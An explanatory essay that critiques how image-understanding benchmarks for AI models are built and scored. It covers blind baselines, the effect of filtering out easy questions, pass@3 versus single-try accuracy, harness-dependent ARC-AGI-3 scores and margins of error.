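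The types of wrong answer are more revealing than their number. In one published example, the new image showed the skin disease porphyria, and four of the five models repeated the original diagnosis, which is consistent with a shortcut. In another, the new image showed a cerebral aneurysm, and all five models chose Paget disease. This was neither the old answer nor the new one, so the models evidently reacted to the image but misread it. Counting repeated answers across the whole set would show which kind of error was more common.

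Paired scoring, which gives credit only when a model gets both versions right, also helps. Scores of 83.3% and 51.7% are compatible with anything from 35.0% to 51.7% of pairs being fully correct:

a + b − 100% ≤ both right ≤ the smaller of a and b

where a and b are the two scores. The low end would mean that many of the correct answers to new images came from questions the model had failed in their original form. MMVP, the test built from pictures that CLIP confuses, scores pairs in this way.

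Gu and colleagues average five of their tests into a single robustness score, which is hard to interpret and much less useful than the separate results. One component penalises a model for losing accuracy when the image is removed, and another penalises it for staying above chance without the image. A model that reads every image perfectly and guesses without one would fall from 100% to 20% on questions that need the image. This is the correct behaviour, but the first component would count it as fragility. The score also penalises models for improving when the wrong options become irrelevant.

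### Questions that people find easy

*HumanSightBench* checks every question, not just a sample, for whether people can answer it. To enter the test, a question had to pass five gates:

1. Its wording is clear, including what to count and how to treat partly hidden objects.
2. It has only one right answer.
3. The image alone supports that answer.
4. Three adults, working separately, all answer it correctly.
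5. Nobody can infer the answer from the text.

The adults had 60 seconds per question and could zoom in, but they couldn't edit the image or see any model's answers. Su and colleagues' final set has 2,876 questions in seven categories. GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall among the eight models tested, at 65.6%. It did best at telling similar things apart, with 83.4%. It solved at most 27.5% of the counting questions, but there are only 131 of them.

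In one of the published errors, all four models shown read the misspelled word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout". In another, they mistook a panda hidden in zigzag stripes for a cat, a tiger or a fox. These errors look like the language priors and weak grasp of overall shape that other researchers found with altered animals and silhouettes, though a few chosen examples can't establish how common either problem is.

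Some test items raise doubts about the screening process. The protocol is supposed to remove questions that require extensive counting, but one remaining task is to count the rings that match the colour of a marked ring, and the answer is 106. Few people could count that many reliably in a minute.

After the gates, Su and colleagues removed questions that models already solved reliably. The paper doesn't state which models they used, what the threshold was or how many questions they removed, so readers can't work out the score on the full set. This filtering could lower scores a great deal. Suppose a model fails 500 of 10,000 questions that people find easy, which is 95% accuracy. If the designers then discard 9,000 of the questions it solved, it fails 500 of the remaining 1,000, and its score drops to 50% even though its visual ability is the same.

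GPT-6 Astra's other results suggest that something like this happened. It read text as accurately as people did in the comparison by Rasheed and colleagues, but scored only 58.0% in the text-reading category here. The tests also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the screening. Still, 58.0% is a poor estimate of how often the model would read an ordinary street sign correctly.

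Screening can also distort rankings. A model used to screen questions will tend to score lower than an equally good model that wasn't, because the remaining questions are disproportionately ones it got wrong. ImageNet-A is an extreme case, since it contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong.

Selection also affects the human side of the comparison. A human score of 100% would be too high, because the remaining questions are only those that three people all got right. If each person has a 90% chance of answering some type of question correctly, all three will succeed 73% of the time, and the questions that pass will include many that a fourth person would miss. Su and colleagues sensibly don't publish an overall human score.

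Removing easy questions makes sense if the goal is to find what to fix next. It also makes progress easier to measure, since a test that every model passes can't show which model is better.

### Right once or right every time

*HumanSightBench* gives each model three tries and counts a question as solved if any of them is right. This measure, called pass@3, raises the models' scores, while the screening lowers them, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

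If a model has the same probability p of answering correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, then

P(right at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)³

P(right every time) = p³

| Chance per try | Right at least once in three | Right all three times |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |

If a model has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly on each of three independent tries, it will get about 78.4% of the questions right at least once and 6.4% right all three times. In practice the tries aren't independent, because some questions are much easier for a model than others. If a model always solved the same 40% of the questions and never solved the rest, both figures would be 40%. The gap between them shows how much a model's success on the same question varies from one try to the next.

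GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6% is consistent with a single-try accuracy anywhere from 21.9% to 65.6%. Its single-try accuracy would be 21.9% if it solved each question counted in that score only once in three tries, and 65.6% if its answers never varied. If every question were equally hard, it would be about 30%. For counting, the range is 9.2% to 27.5%.

The best measure depends on whether the user can recognise a right answer. A programmer can run three versions of a program and keep the one that works, so one correct answer in three is enough. Someone who asks how many rings are in a picture can't test the answers this way. Asked three times about the picture with 106 rings, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. A user who had only those answers would have no good way to choose among them, so the more relevant figures are the accuracy of a single try and the share of questions a model gets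 right every time.

### The software around the model

A score can also change with the software around the model, even when the model and the questions stay the same. The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, although it measures exploration and planning more than visual perception. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

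ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had used two harnesses, the programs that pass information between a model and a game. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
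|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra scored higher with the second harness at the lowest reasoning effort than with the first at the highest, and it cost less, about $18,800 compared with $26,100. Reasoning effort made a large difference when the model had to rely on its notes, and almost none when it kept its earlier work.

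Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same simple interface, while the Provider Adapter shows what a customer could get from a model with its maker's software. An identical interface isn't perfectly neutral, though. If developers trained a model to build on its earlier reasoning, software that discards that reasoning puts it at a disadvantage that another model might not share.

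Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol. Weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that Sol's score also depended heavily on the harness. The two settings keep earlier reasoning and condense long conversations.

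Image tests have the same problem, as Kimi K3's BabyVision scores with and without help showed. *HumanSightBench* gave some models the original images and others resized ones, so part of the difference between two models' scores may come from the images. People could zoom in on the originals, which makes comparing models with people even less fair.

### What a sound test should report

Designers of an image test should first publish the blind baseline (the model's score without the images) alongside the normal score, with the chance level and the exact prompt. They should record refusals separately from wrong answers, because refusing to answer without the image is correct. They should also run the baseline again for each new model, since the model's training data may include the questions.

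For each perturbation, the test report should give the right answer before and after the change, with evidence that people can still find it. It should state how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. When the right answer changes, it should also state how often a model repeated the old one. It should include a score on ordinary reference data so that readers can calculate effective robustness and tell a brittle model from a weak one.

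Test designers who remove easy questions should name the models they used to identify them, state the threshold for removal and keep a random sample of the original questions. A few hundred would be enough for a rough estimate of accuracy on the original set. The sample matters more than any later correction, because nobody can reconstruct the discarded questions from the ones that remain.

The number of questions limits how precise any of these figures can be. For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

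± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

The margin of error for GPT-6 Astra's 27.5% on 131 counting questions is 7.6 points either way. Several abilities in *HumanSightBench* have only ten questions each, so a single answer moves the score by ten points. The margin of error accounts only for chance in which questions the test included, not for variation between tries. Measuring that variation requires repeated runs, which the RoboColiseum comparison, for example, lacked.

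Test reports should describe the whole system behind each score, including the model version, image resolution, tools, reasoning effort and cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now identifies which harness produced each result, and other tests could do the same at almost no expense.

A hospital choosing a system can run its own tests instead of waiting for better published ones. It can take past scans that have confirmed diagnoses and have never been online, and run each one several times through the exact software it plans to use. It can then repeat the questions without the scans, and again with scans from a different machine. With 100 cases, the margin of error is close to ten percentage points, which is too wide to separate two good systems but narrow enough to detect one that does almost as well without the scans.
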